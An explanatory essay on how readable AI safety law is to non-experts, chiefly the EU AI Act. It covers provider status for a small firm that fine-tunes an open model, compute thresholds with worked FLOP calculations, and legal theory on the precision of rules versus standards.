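# Making AI Safety Rules Legible to Non-Experts

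## Who has to understand an AI safety rule

AI safety rules are legal duties meant to limit harm from artificial intelligence. Legislatures and agencies write them using technical terms from both law and machine learning, and few of the people who must vote on the rules or obey them are trained in both fields. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026, shows this difficulty most clearly in the case of a small company.

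A hypothetical ten-person software firm sells letting agents an assistant that answers tenants' questions about leases and repairs. The firm downloaded an open language model, which its developer lets anyone use and alter, and fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on the firm's own examples. It sells the product in the EU under its own name. The owner has heard that "providers" carry most of the Act's duties and wants to know whether the firm has become one.

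The amended AI Act defines a provider in a single sentence, as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (a model able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks), or has one developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition doesn't settle whether a firm that alters someone else's model has developed one. For that, the firm's owner has to turn to the thirty-odd pages of *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published by the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. The Commission acknowledges there that the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider. In its view, this happens only when the change to the model is significant, and it offers the amount of computing used for the change as a rough test. The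 Commission's shorter *General FAQ* adds that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider, so a ten-person firm that alters a model almost certainly does not become one.

An owner who read only those passages would get the wrong answer, because they concern models and the firm also sells a system, the finished product around the model. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission notes that a company that builds another company's model into a system and markets it may be the provider of that system. So the firm is probably the provider of the assistant but not of the model. For a tenants' helpline, the provider's duties are light, mainly making sure people know they are talking to a machine. If a customer then asks for a version that filters job applications, that version falls under the Act's high-risk uses and the firm takes on much heavier obligations. This reading is provisional,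 since the guidelines do not bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.

### What legibility means

A rule is legible to the extent that its intended readers can tell, from the text and the help provided, whether it covers them and what it requires. Legibility depends on the reader as much as on the text, so the same clause can be legible to a large laboratory's lawyers and illegible to the owner of a ten-person firm. The help also matters, since the owner got closer to an answer from the guidelines than from the Act.

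Legibility is different from simplicity. A duty to "develop AI responsibly" would be about as simple as a law can be, but no engineer could tell from it what to do. Brevity doesn't guarantee legibility either. The definition of a provider is brief, which is partly why the owner ended up with thirty pages of explanation.

Law needs precision, but precision can make a rule harder to understand. Civil Service Quarterly's *Legislation.gov.uk and good law* (2014), an article on making British statutes easier to use, notes that "precision can be complicated". In AI law, even a short, precise test can be opaque. Under the Commission's working test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general-purpose AI model or not*, a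 Commission spokesperson called this a fairly straightforward criterion that companies should find fairly easy to check. That may well be true for a company that trained the model and kept its records, but a legislator deciding whether the threshold should be higher learns almost nothing from the test.

Lawmakers sometimes concede that a rule was unclear to the people who had to apply it. Under European Union law, many products count as high-risk only if the AI in them is a "safety component". In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the legislature accepted that the original definition was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems qualified, and that the high-risk class might therefore grow wider than intended. Under the new wording, a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent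 or reduce risks to health and safety. A feature meant only for convenience or efficiency is not covered.

The political scientist James Scott uses "legible" in a different sense, to describe how easily a state's officials, as strangers, can identify the people and places they govern. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) explains this usage.

### The readers

Statutes once had a mostly professional audience. But *When laws become too complex* (2013), by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the British government's bills, describes a broad range of people searching for laws online and being baffled by what they find. An AI safety rule has at least six kinds of reader, and they need different things from it.

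Legislators are the first to read an AI safety rule. Before they vote, they must be able to foresee whom a clause will apply to and what it will require, and to judge amendments to it. For example, they need to know whether multiplying a threshold by ten would exempt two companies from a duty or nearly all of them. They don't need to know how to run a test on a model.

Large developers employ both lawyers and engineers, and they need rules that let them plan. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model meets the EU AI Act's upper compute threshold, or once it becomes known that the model will meet it. A company can comply only if it can forecast how much compute the model will use before training ends.

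A small firm first needs to find out, cheaply, whether the rule applies to it at all. The European Union legislature noted in the Omnibus that most companies in the EU are small or medium-sized, and that most of those are small or very small. For many of them, little of the Act applies. If the text makes this hard to discover, they spend money finding out without making anyone safer.

Many firms will never read an AI safety rule themselves and will hear about it from an adviser. Mark Janis and Timothy Holbrook, writing in the *Minnesota Law Review*, describe the same problem in patent law, whose rules aim to encourage innovators but mostly reach them through lawyers, investors and managers. They propose designing each rule for its probable audience, weighing the rule's complexity against how close that audience is to it. Applied to AI, this would make complex duties acceptable for a handful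 of laboratories with legal departments, but complexity would be a drawback in the test of who is covered, because every firm has to apply it.

Regulators must be able to recognise a breach and prove it against a company that disputes it. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, but national authorities supervise most other systems, so regulators in 27 countries also have to read the wording the same way. Courts are usually the last to interpret a rule, and they have to settle on one meaning in a dispute that the drafters may not have foreseen.

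The public mostly relies on the rule without having to comply with it. Once the high-risk duties apply, a business that uses a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people that it does. A rejected job applicant benefits from such a notice only if they can understand it and work out what they may do next.

### The technical vocabulary

A model is to an AI system roughly what an engine is to a car. The ten-person firm took a free model, tuned it and sells a system built on it. A provider makes the product or puts its name on it, and is responsible for it even if another company built it. A deployer uses an AI system in its work and need not have built it. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer.

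Several AI laws use training compute to determine who is covered. To train a model, a computer works through many examples and uses arithmetic to repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as adding two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, much as an odometer reading is the total distance a car has travelled. Engineers also write FLOPS, with a capital S, for operations per second, which is a measure of speed. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, or the law presumes that they do.

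The numbers are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. 10²³ is a 1 followed by 23 zeros, and a person doing one sum a second would need about three million billion years to do that many. The small raised number misleads people, because 10²⁵ looks only slightly bigger than 10²³ to an untrained eye but is a hundred times bigger. 10²³ can also turn into 1023 when someone pastes it into an email as plain text.

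An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The nearest everyday equivalent is a driving test, in which an examiner watches a candidate drive a set route and guesses how they would drive on other roads. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke the model into doing harm. The comparison doesn't cover adversarial testing, because a driving examiner doesn't urge the candidate to speed.

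### The layers of a legal regime

The 10²⁵ FLOP figure is in the AI Act itself. The 10²³ figure comes from the Commission's guidelines and has much less legal force, but a reader can't tell that from the number. Research by the UK National Archives, described in SCL's *legislation.gov.uk and good law*, found that people struggle with legislation partly because there is so much of it and the connections between its parts are not obvious. A reader needs a mental picture of how the whole thing works, which for the AI Act has five layers.

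| Layer | Who writes it | Example | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments | The AI Act | Yes |
| Delegated or agency rule | The Commission, under a power in the statute | Acts due by August 2027 that may limit duties overlapping with product-safety law | Yes, within the limits of that power |
| Technical standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | A standard on quality management, published in October 2026 | No, but a firm that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption that it complies |
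| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process the Commission organises | The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No, though a provider may use it to demonstrate compliance |
| Guidance | The Commission | The 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models | No |

Delegated rules come in two forms in the EU. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that a delegated act amends or adds non-essential elements of a law, and an implementing act ensures that the law is applied uniformly. Federal agency regulations serve a similar purpose in the United States. These rules can change numbers that people have memorised. The Commission must adjust the 10²⁵ threshold when technology makes that necessary, and reviewing it was among the priorities for 2026.

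Technical standards turn a general duty into steps an engineer can follow, but most do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models and was instead pointing companies to the code of practice, which carries no presumption of compliance.

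A firm with a chatbot can encounter the same duty at three of these layers. The Act requires the firm to disclose AI-generated content, a voluntary code suggests how to comply, and guidelines explain what the duty covers. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the code came out on 10 June 2026 and the guidelines on 20 July, thirteen days before the duty took effect on 2 August. The 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI came out fifteen days before the duties they explain took effect. A large developer can follow the drafts through the consultations, but a company of ten people probably sees only the final version, when there is little time left to act on it.

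### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The Act regulates AI systems according to their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. For systems, the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview page for the public, describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Systems at the second level, high risk, either serve a use on a list that includes sorting CVs and scoring exams, or belong to a product already under safety law, such as a medical device. Systems at the third level have only transparency duties, and the Act sets no specific requirements for the many that remain. All providers of general-purpose models must provide some documentation and have a copyright policy, with partial exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP,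 must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

These parts take effect on different dates. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission also gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

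The high-risk duties for listed uses were also due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Omnibus postponed the first set to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The European Union legislature said it did so because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, so a shortage of the help that makes a rule legible contributed to the delay. Until the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, a firm selling CV-sorting software was still legally bound to be ready by August.

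## The trade-off between clarity, ease of application and fit

The AI Act's short definition of a provider leaves more cases open than the Commission's long guidelines do. Lawyers debated this kind of trade-off long before AI. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides a rule's precision into three properties. Clarity means that the words have one well-defined meaning for the people who use them. Ease of application means that a reader can apply the rule to a real case without excessive effort. Fit means that the rule covers the conduct it is meant to cover and nothing else. Diver called these transparency, accessibility and congruence, but in AI law "transparency" means disclosure.

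### Three ways to retire a pilot

Diver's main example was a real rule. From 1959 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, barred anyone aged 60 or over from flying commercial airliners. (Congress raised the age to 65 in 2007.) Diver supposed that the aim was to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeded the cost of replacing them. He then compared three ways of writing the rule:

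- a fixed age limit of 60
- a ban on any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk of an accident"
- a set of tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other measurements, and show which combinations disqualify a pilot.

An age limit of sixty for pilots is clear, because everyone understands what it means to turn sixty, and it is easy to apply. But it fits poorly, because it grounds many pilots who could fly safely for years and may allow some dangerous younger ones to keep flying.

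The ban on unreasonable risk seems to fit better, since it more or less restates the aim, but two examiners could reach opposite verdicts on the same pilot. It is also harder to apply than its length suggests, because anyone who takes it seriously has to weigh health, age and experience, the same factors the tables list. The tables are objective and may separate safe pilots from unsafe ones quite accurately, but using them takes a lot of work.

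Diver tried to repair the age limit by adding an exception for robust older pilots, but each wording sacrificed clarity, fit or ease of application. An exception for the "reasonably healthy" is unclear. An exception for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but a poor guide to who can fly. An accurate medical exception requires the tables again. Adding a list of factors to the risk test helps little unless the rule also specifies how much each factor counts.

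Diver also suggested an experiment for measuring the three properties. A researcher would ask a sample of the rule's readers to apply it to hypothetical cases. Clarity would be how often the readers agreed with one another, and ease of application would be how little time or money they spent. Fit would be how often their answers matched the ones the rulemaker wanted. Diver considered these measures expensive and only approximate.

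The FAA's age limit survived decades of criticism despite its poor fit. The agency admitted from the start that its data did not point to any particular age. A study that Congress ordered found no convincing medical evidence for 60 or any other age, but it also found no set of tests that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace the limit. By 1983, between 500 and 1,000 airline pilots were turning 60 each year, and training a replacement cost about $250,000. Diver still narrowly favoured the rule, partly because a looser test would have led to many expensive hearings. His reasoning suggests that a crude limit is hard to replace until its critics can offer a better test.

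### The AI counterparts

Each way of writing the pilot rule has a rough counterpart in AI law.

| Pilot rule | AI rule of a similar form | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire at 60 | Duties for models above a compute threshold | Clarity | Fit, because compute is only a rough stand-in for danger |
| No "unreasonable risk" | A duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations | Fit, if experts apply it well | Clarity, because experts can disagree about what is adequate |
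| Medical tables | A detailed list of high-risk uses | Fit, because a list can treat CV-sorting differently from spell-checking | Ease of application, because a firm must compare its product with each entry |

The comparison is loose. Pilots know their age without calculating it, but developers have to count or estimate their training compute. The list of high-risk uses also contains words that need interpreting, so it is less clear than a table of blood pressures.

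Two of Diver's other cases suggest that the right form depends heavily on who applies the rule. In 1978 the US Social Security Administration adopted a "grid", a real version of the medical tables, which used a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience to decide whether they counted as disabled. Officials in fifty state agencies and about 700 judges decided claims from more than a million applicants a year. Diver thought the grid's complexity was tolerable because claimants didn't have to plan their behaviour around it. With a list of high-risk AI uses, however, a firm has to work out for itself whether its product is on the list before selling it.

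Bank licences were at the other extreme. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks in the United States, judged applicants on vague factors such as their management and prospects. Diver found this reasonable too, because there were only about 120 applications a year and one central office decided them all. The EU's evaluation duty is closer to this case, because it applies to a few large developers and only the European Commission enforces it.

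### Who pays for precision

Economists of law have tried to turn these judgements into a calculation. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner (1974) weighed the costs of different forms of law and their effects on behaviour. Diver's list of costs, loosely based on theirs, covers failures to comply, cases that the rule wrongly catches or misses, and the work of writing and applying the rule.

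The Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow developed the argument in 1992 and later summarised it in *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997). He distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard would ban the release of hazardous substances and leave a court to decide afterwards which ones they were. Either way, somebody has to find out what is hazardous. Under a rule, the government does most of that work once, before anyone acts. Under a standard, each business has to investigate or guess, and the court has to investigate again when there is a dispute.

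Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaners. There are many small ones, and few could work out what their waste does to a river, so it makes sense for the government to specify how to dispose of it. If the government wrote a similar rule for a chemical that hardly anyone uses, it might do a lot of research for a case that never comes up. Rules therefore tend to suit common activities, while standards suit activities so varied that any particular situation is rare.

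Readers' skill matters as well as their number. In 1983 guidelines that drew on Diver's research, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies consider more precise rules when compliance is likely to be a problem. It noted that a large and relatively unsophisticated audience makes such problems worse.

The number of people who must interpret a rule can greatly affect the total time spent on it. Suppose an AI law contains two vaguely worded duties. Twenty large developers each spend 200 hours working out what the evaluation duty requires, or 4,000 hours in total. For the other duty, 200,000 small deployers each spend 5 hours working out whether they use a high-risk system, or 1,000,000 hours in total. The deployers together spend 250 times as long as the developers, although each deployer spends only a fortieth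 as long as a developer.

Now suppose that officials could make either duty precise with 10,000 hours of extra work. If hours are the only cost, the work is worthwhile when

*extra drafting hours < number of readers × hours saved per reader.*

Each developer would have to save more than 500 hours on the evaluation duty, which is impossible because each spends only 200 on it. Each deployer would need to save only a little over three minutes on the high-risk test.

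The calculation leaves out the quality of the answers. A developer's lawyers will probably understand the evaluation duty after 200 hours, but the owner of a small firm may still be wrong after five. The calculation also treats time spent on the law purely as a loss. Kaplow warns against this with the example of complex rules on which routes lorries may take with hazardous loads. Most drivers can ignore such rules because they never carry anything dangerous, and the few who regularly do will learn them, to everyone's benefit. A low total may also mean only that few people are reading the law.

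The label "rule" or "standard" can mislead, because Kaplow's analysis depends on how much people can know in advance, whatever the wording. If everyone expects a court to rely on a particular government study, a vague ban on hazardous releases works almost like a list of what is banned. The EU's code of practice may similarly give developers a fairly good idea of what evaluations the Commission will accept.

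Legislatures don't always have a reason to choose the form that suits their readers. Diver pointed out that precise wording brings disagreements into the open, so a large group of lawmakers finds it easier to agree on something vague. That may be partly why the AI Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider. As a result, these firms have to do extra reading.

### Must the public be able to understand legislation?

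Counting readers' hours only makes sense if the public needs to understand the law in the first place, and some legal scholars doubt that it does. Crawford (2024), in *The problem of complex legislation*, sets out their arguments and defends the traditional view against them. No single scholar makes the whole case, but its parts fit together roughly like this:

1. Most modern statutes instruct officials and do not tell the public how to behave.
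2. Members of the public need to know only the rules they must obey.
3. They can learn those rules from lawyers, officials and guidance, without understanding the statute.
4. If officials apply the law wrongly, the person affected can challenge the decision.
5. So the public does not need to be able to understand statutes.

The legal scholar Edward Rubin, the main defender of the first premise, argues that even a law that creates a crime is really an instruction to officials to charge, try and punish people. Crawford agrees that most statutes do more than lay down rules of conduct, but notes that offences now appear in laws on subjects as varied as company management and hairdressing. The first premise is weak for AI law in any case, since much of the AI Act imposes duties directly on businesses.

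Crawford disputes the second premise, arguing that people also need to know about their rights and benefits. People don't claim benefits they have never heard of, and a job applicant who doesn't know that a company must disclose its use of a high-risk AI system is similarly unlikely to notice when it doesn't.

Crawford takes the third premise most seriously. If guidance can tell people everything they need, lawmakers can make statutes as complex as they like. The philosopher Andrei Marmor adds that people can hire a lawyer if necessary. Crawford replies that hardly anyone will pay a lawyer to find out whether they need a parking permit, so most people rely on free explanations from the government. Those explanations can change the meaning of the law, and in many countries the courts don't have to follow them. US courts used to defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes, but the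 Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Someone who relies on an incorrect official explanation may have little legal protection. The ten-person firm has a similar problem, because it depends on guidelines that the EU's highest court could reject.

The fourth premise comes from Vincent Chiao, who argues that the ability to contest decisions can protect people even when nobody could have known the law beforehand. Crawford points out that complex law also makes it harder to recognise a good case and more expensive to bring one. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions makes about 12 million social security decisions a year. In the year to March 2023, people in England and Wales made 2,490 applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official decision was lawful, across all types of decision. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because people can complain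 more cheaply in other ways, such as going to an ombudsman, but it suggests that courts can correct only a small fraction of mistakes.

Another defense of vague laws is that they make people think. Jeremy Waldron notes that a driver can follow an instruction to drive at a "reasonable and proper" speed without being given a number. Crawford accepts this where people already have similar ideas of what is reasonable. Most drivers have some sense of a safe speed, but few people outside the field have any idea what an adequate evaluation of an AI model would be.

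Crawford makes the fairly modest demand that an average person should be able to find a law, navigate it and understand its effect reasonably well with reasonable effort. Crawford doesn't say how much effort is reasonable, and allows that laws addressed to specialist regulators or corporations might not have to meet this standard. That exception could apply to the evaluation duty, but not to the test of who is covered. Crawford adds that voters can't judge their legislators' work if they can't understand it.

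### Separate messages for citizens and officials

If the public and officials need different things from the law, perhaps they could be given different rules. Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, explored this idea in criminal law by imagining the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms. The public receives "conduct rules" about how to behave, and officials receive "decision rules" about how to treat people who break them. Dan-Cohen called this arrangement acoustic separation.

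His example is duress, when someone commits a crime because of a threat. If the law excuses such people, others may give in to threats too easily. If it doesn't, courts will punish people for doing what the judge might have done in their place. In the soundproof world, the public learns only that the crime is forbidden, while judges learn that they should not punish someone who acted under duress, so the law can deter crime and still be merciful.

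Dan-Cohen argued that real societies are partly soundproof, because some messages reach officials more easily than they reach the public. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), a website that explains legal ideas, describes how judges could exploit this. They could announce that ignorance of the law is no excuse, and then excuse an ignorant defendant in technical language that only lawyers would understand.

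An obvious objection is that this permits deception. In the judges' case, the public statement is false. Dan-Cohen said he was interpreting legal practice, not endorsing it. He thought separate messages were compatible with the rule of law, but that this compatibility did not make them legitimate.

Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, replied that the separation would be unfair and would not work. Courts publish their judgments and jurors talk, so the decision rules would leak, reaching officials, lawyers and habitual criminals first. Those people could take advantage of the law's leniency while everyone else lived by the harsher version. People who thought the law was harsher than it was might also lose respect for it. Singer doubted that the criminal law's actual defences worked as Dan-Cohen described, but saw something similar in sentencing, where the law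 threatens heavy penalties and often allows much lighter ones.

An AI regulator could also be tempted to warn the public that any firm that alters a model could have a provider's duties, while privately telling its staff to ignore small firms. A cautious small firm might then drop a lawful product, while a competitor with a well-connected lawyer who knew this would carry on. By contrast, publishing a plain summary for small firms and a technical annex for engineers deceives no one, provided that the two documents agree and anyone can read both.

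### What the model leaves out

The pilot example doesn't show the problem of evasion, because pilots can't change their age. A developer, however, can stop training a model just below a compute threshold. Diver expected clear rules to discourage evasion, since breaches are easier to prove, but Kaplow mentions that specific rules can help people get around the law, as happens with tax. Both effects are possible at once, because a clear threshold makes a breach harder to deny but also shows developers exactly how to avoid the duty. In the invented example, each developer might spend some of its 200 hours looking for a way to avoid the rule.

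The idea that the government has to work out a precise rule only once also depends on the rule staying the same. The Administrative Conference warned that precise rules are most likely to fit poorly when they cover many different kinds of conduct or when the conduct changes quickly, and both are true of AI. Kaplow answers that the government can revise a rule, and that people still benefit from its guidance in the meantime. But readers also have to learn each revision. If the government changed the list of high-risk uses and each of the 200,000 deployers spent one hour on the new version, they would spend 200,000 hours in total, fifty times as many as all the developers spent on the evaluation duty.

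The model works least well for readers who wrongly believe they understand the rule. Kaplow assumes that people decide whether it is worth paying to learn the law, although he allows that they may misjudge this. A reader who feels sure has no reason to look further. Suppose the owner of the ten-person firm reads that fine-tuning rarely makes anyone a provider, and stops after five minutes. The reader-hours calculation would count this as a saving compared with an owner who spent five hours and got the right answer. Diver's experiment might not reveal the problem either. If most owners quickly made the same mistake, the rule would score well on both clarity and ease of application, and only a comparison with the answers the rulemaker wanted would show that the owners were wrong.

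## Compute thresholds: easy to read, hard to apply

The ten-person firm can check whether fine-tuning has made it the provider of a model by comparing its own training compute with the original developer's. The comparison takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the firm has to find the right numbers. Other compute thresholds are hard to apply for the same reason. Almost anyone can read the number in the law, but a firm may lack the records and technical knowledge to tell whether a model is above or below it.

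### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

Ideally, lawmakers would sort AI models by what they can do, but that is hard to define. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission concluded that it could not list the tasks a model must perform to count as general-purpose, because models and their uses vary too much. It used training compute instead, which it called an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities.

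Developers can measure compute because they know which chips they used and for how long. They can also predict it before training, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. The AI Act's preamble notes that companies allocate computing resources before training begins, so they can tell in advance whether a model will pass a threshold.

More capable models also tend to need more compute to train. A model usually improves when it has more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and when it learns from more examples. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so a single threshold can cover both. The Commission also wanted a simple test, because many companies would have to apply it.

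### The current thresholds

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute is a proxy for "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 Omnibus did not delay the duties on systemic-risk models.

Passing the 10²⁵ threshold creates a strong presumption about which duties apply, but a provider can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Pointing to safeguards won't succeed, because the Commission's view is that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same class as those above it if its capabilities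 or impact are equivalent.

Two American states set the threshold ten times higher and also take company size into account. California's SB 53 covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that California's count includes fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

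New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two figures. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report. Large frontier developers must also write and publish safety protocols.

| Source | Compute | Further test | Consequence |
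|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | More than 10²³ FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Probably a general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None, but the provider can contest the result | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue, for the heavier duties | Developer is a "frontier developer" or "large frontier developer" |
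| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California |

The units also differ slightly. New York counts "integer or floating-point operations", which includes arithmetic on whole numbers, while the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations. The notation can also confuse readers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, quotes the state's definition with the figure printed as 10°26, which would be hard to decipher for a reader who didn't already know the number.

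### When is a model general-purpose?

The 10²⁵ threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a provider first has to know whether it has one. The Act's definition requires "significant generality" but gives no number. The preamble says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count.

The Commission set the compute threshold in its test at 10²³ FLOP because developers use roughly that much to train a billion-parameter model on a lot of data. The test also has a condition about outputs, which counts both speech and computer code as language. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP, with no condition about outputs. The Commission explained that several of the models behind the lower figure came from universities and research non-profits, and that it no longer thought them typical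 of what the Act should cover.

To justify the new threshold, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models, with results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, while another with only 600 million was above it because its developer had trained it on eleven times as much text. An owner therefore can't tell from a model's size alone whether it is above the threshold.

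The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, because it does one narrow job. The Commission also excludes models that only sharpen images or write music. In exceptional cases, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose because it can perform a wide range of tasks well. The Commission gives no example of such a model, which makes this exception harder to apply than the other.

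Outsiders often can't apply even the numerical part. The Stack reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be. Epoch specialises in such estimates, yet it was unsure about more than a third of the 327 candidates.

### What counts as training compute

The guidelines give "training compute" two meanings. For most models, it covers only the operations that directly contribute to adjusting the parameters, but for the 10²⁵ threshold it covers all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on only the best ten, the developer must count the compute used to write all 100, unless the answers are publicly accessible.

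Developers can leave out the compute they spend on testing a model or on experiments whose results they discard. They can also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. All operations count equally, whether the chip calculates with many digits or few.

The definition of "training compute" can be hard to find. At least one published copy of the July 2025 guidelines refers readers to paragraph 115, which is about enforcement during the first year. The definition is in paragraph 118.

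Providers may use any method of estimation that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. This tolerance is reasonable for a forecast but makes it harder to tell which models cross the threshold. If a provider honestly estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its estimate is below the threshold, but the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The Commission expects providers in this position to keep monitoring their compute during training.

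The Commission relies heavily on what providers report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. Without such checks, mainly the companies themselves can tell precisely whether a model crosses the threshold.

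### The small firm's sum

As a rough guide, the Commission considers a change to a model significant enough to make the modifier a provider if the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction because training a large model on a given amount of new text takes more compute than training a small one on the same text, and because it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models.

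For many language models, the Commission offers a shortcut that it calls the architecture-based approach:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters, which gives the 6.

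Suppose the open model behind the tenants' assistant has 7 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took

*6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP.*

This is above 10²³ and about sixteen times below 10²⁵, so the model is probably general-purpose but the law doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. One third of the total is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If the firm fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens, it used

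*6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁹) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,*

which is 5,000 times below the limit.

The owner could have reached this answer without any powers of ten. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the owner only needs to compare the amounts of training text. The developer used 15 trillion tokens, so the firm would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion to pass one third, and it used one billion. If the firm trains on the same text several times, each pass counts.

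The developer may not have published how much text it used. If the firm can't be expected to know the original model's compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead: a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. The lower limit, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, applies here. It is roughly six times stricter than the limit based on the developer's real figures, so a firm that lacks this information faces a harder test. This firm still stays well below the fixed limit, using nearly 800 times less compute.

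The hardware-based approach starts from the machines:

*training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved*

Suppose the firm rented eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours, or 10,800 seconds. In its own worked example, the Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for this chip and assumes that training achieves half of it. The result is

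*8 × 10,800 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 = 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP,*

almost the same as before. But some of the inputs would be hard for the owner to find.

| Input | Where the owner might find it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The model's description page | Developers of closed models often keep the number secret |
| Tokens in the original training | The developer's technical report | Many developers don't publish it |
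| Tokens in the firm's fine-tuning | The training software's log | An owner may count documents or words instead |
| Chips and hours | The cloud company's invoice | A service that charges per token may show neither |
| Peak speed | The chip maker's specifications | One chip has several peak speeds, depending on the number format |
| Share of peak speed achieved | Measurements during training | A small firm may never have measured it |

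If the firm had uploaded its examples to the developer's own fine-tuning service, it might not know the hardware figures. The Commission adds that it may then be unclear who modified the model. The modifier could be whoever controls the model's parameters, which with a hosted service is often the original developer.

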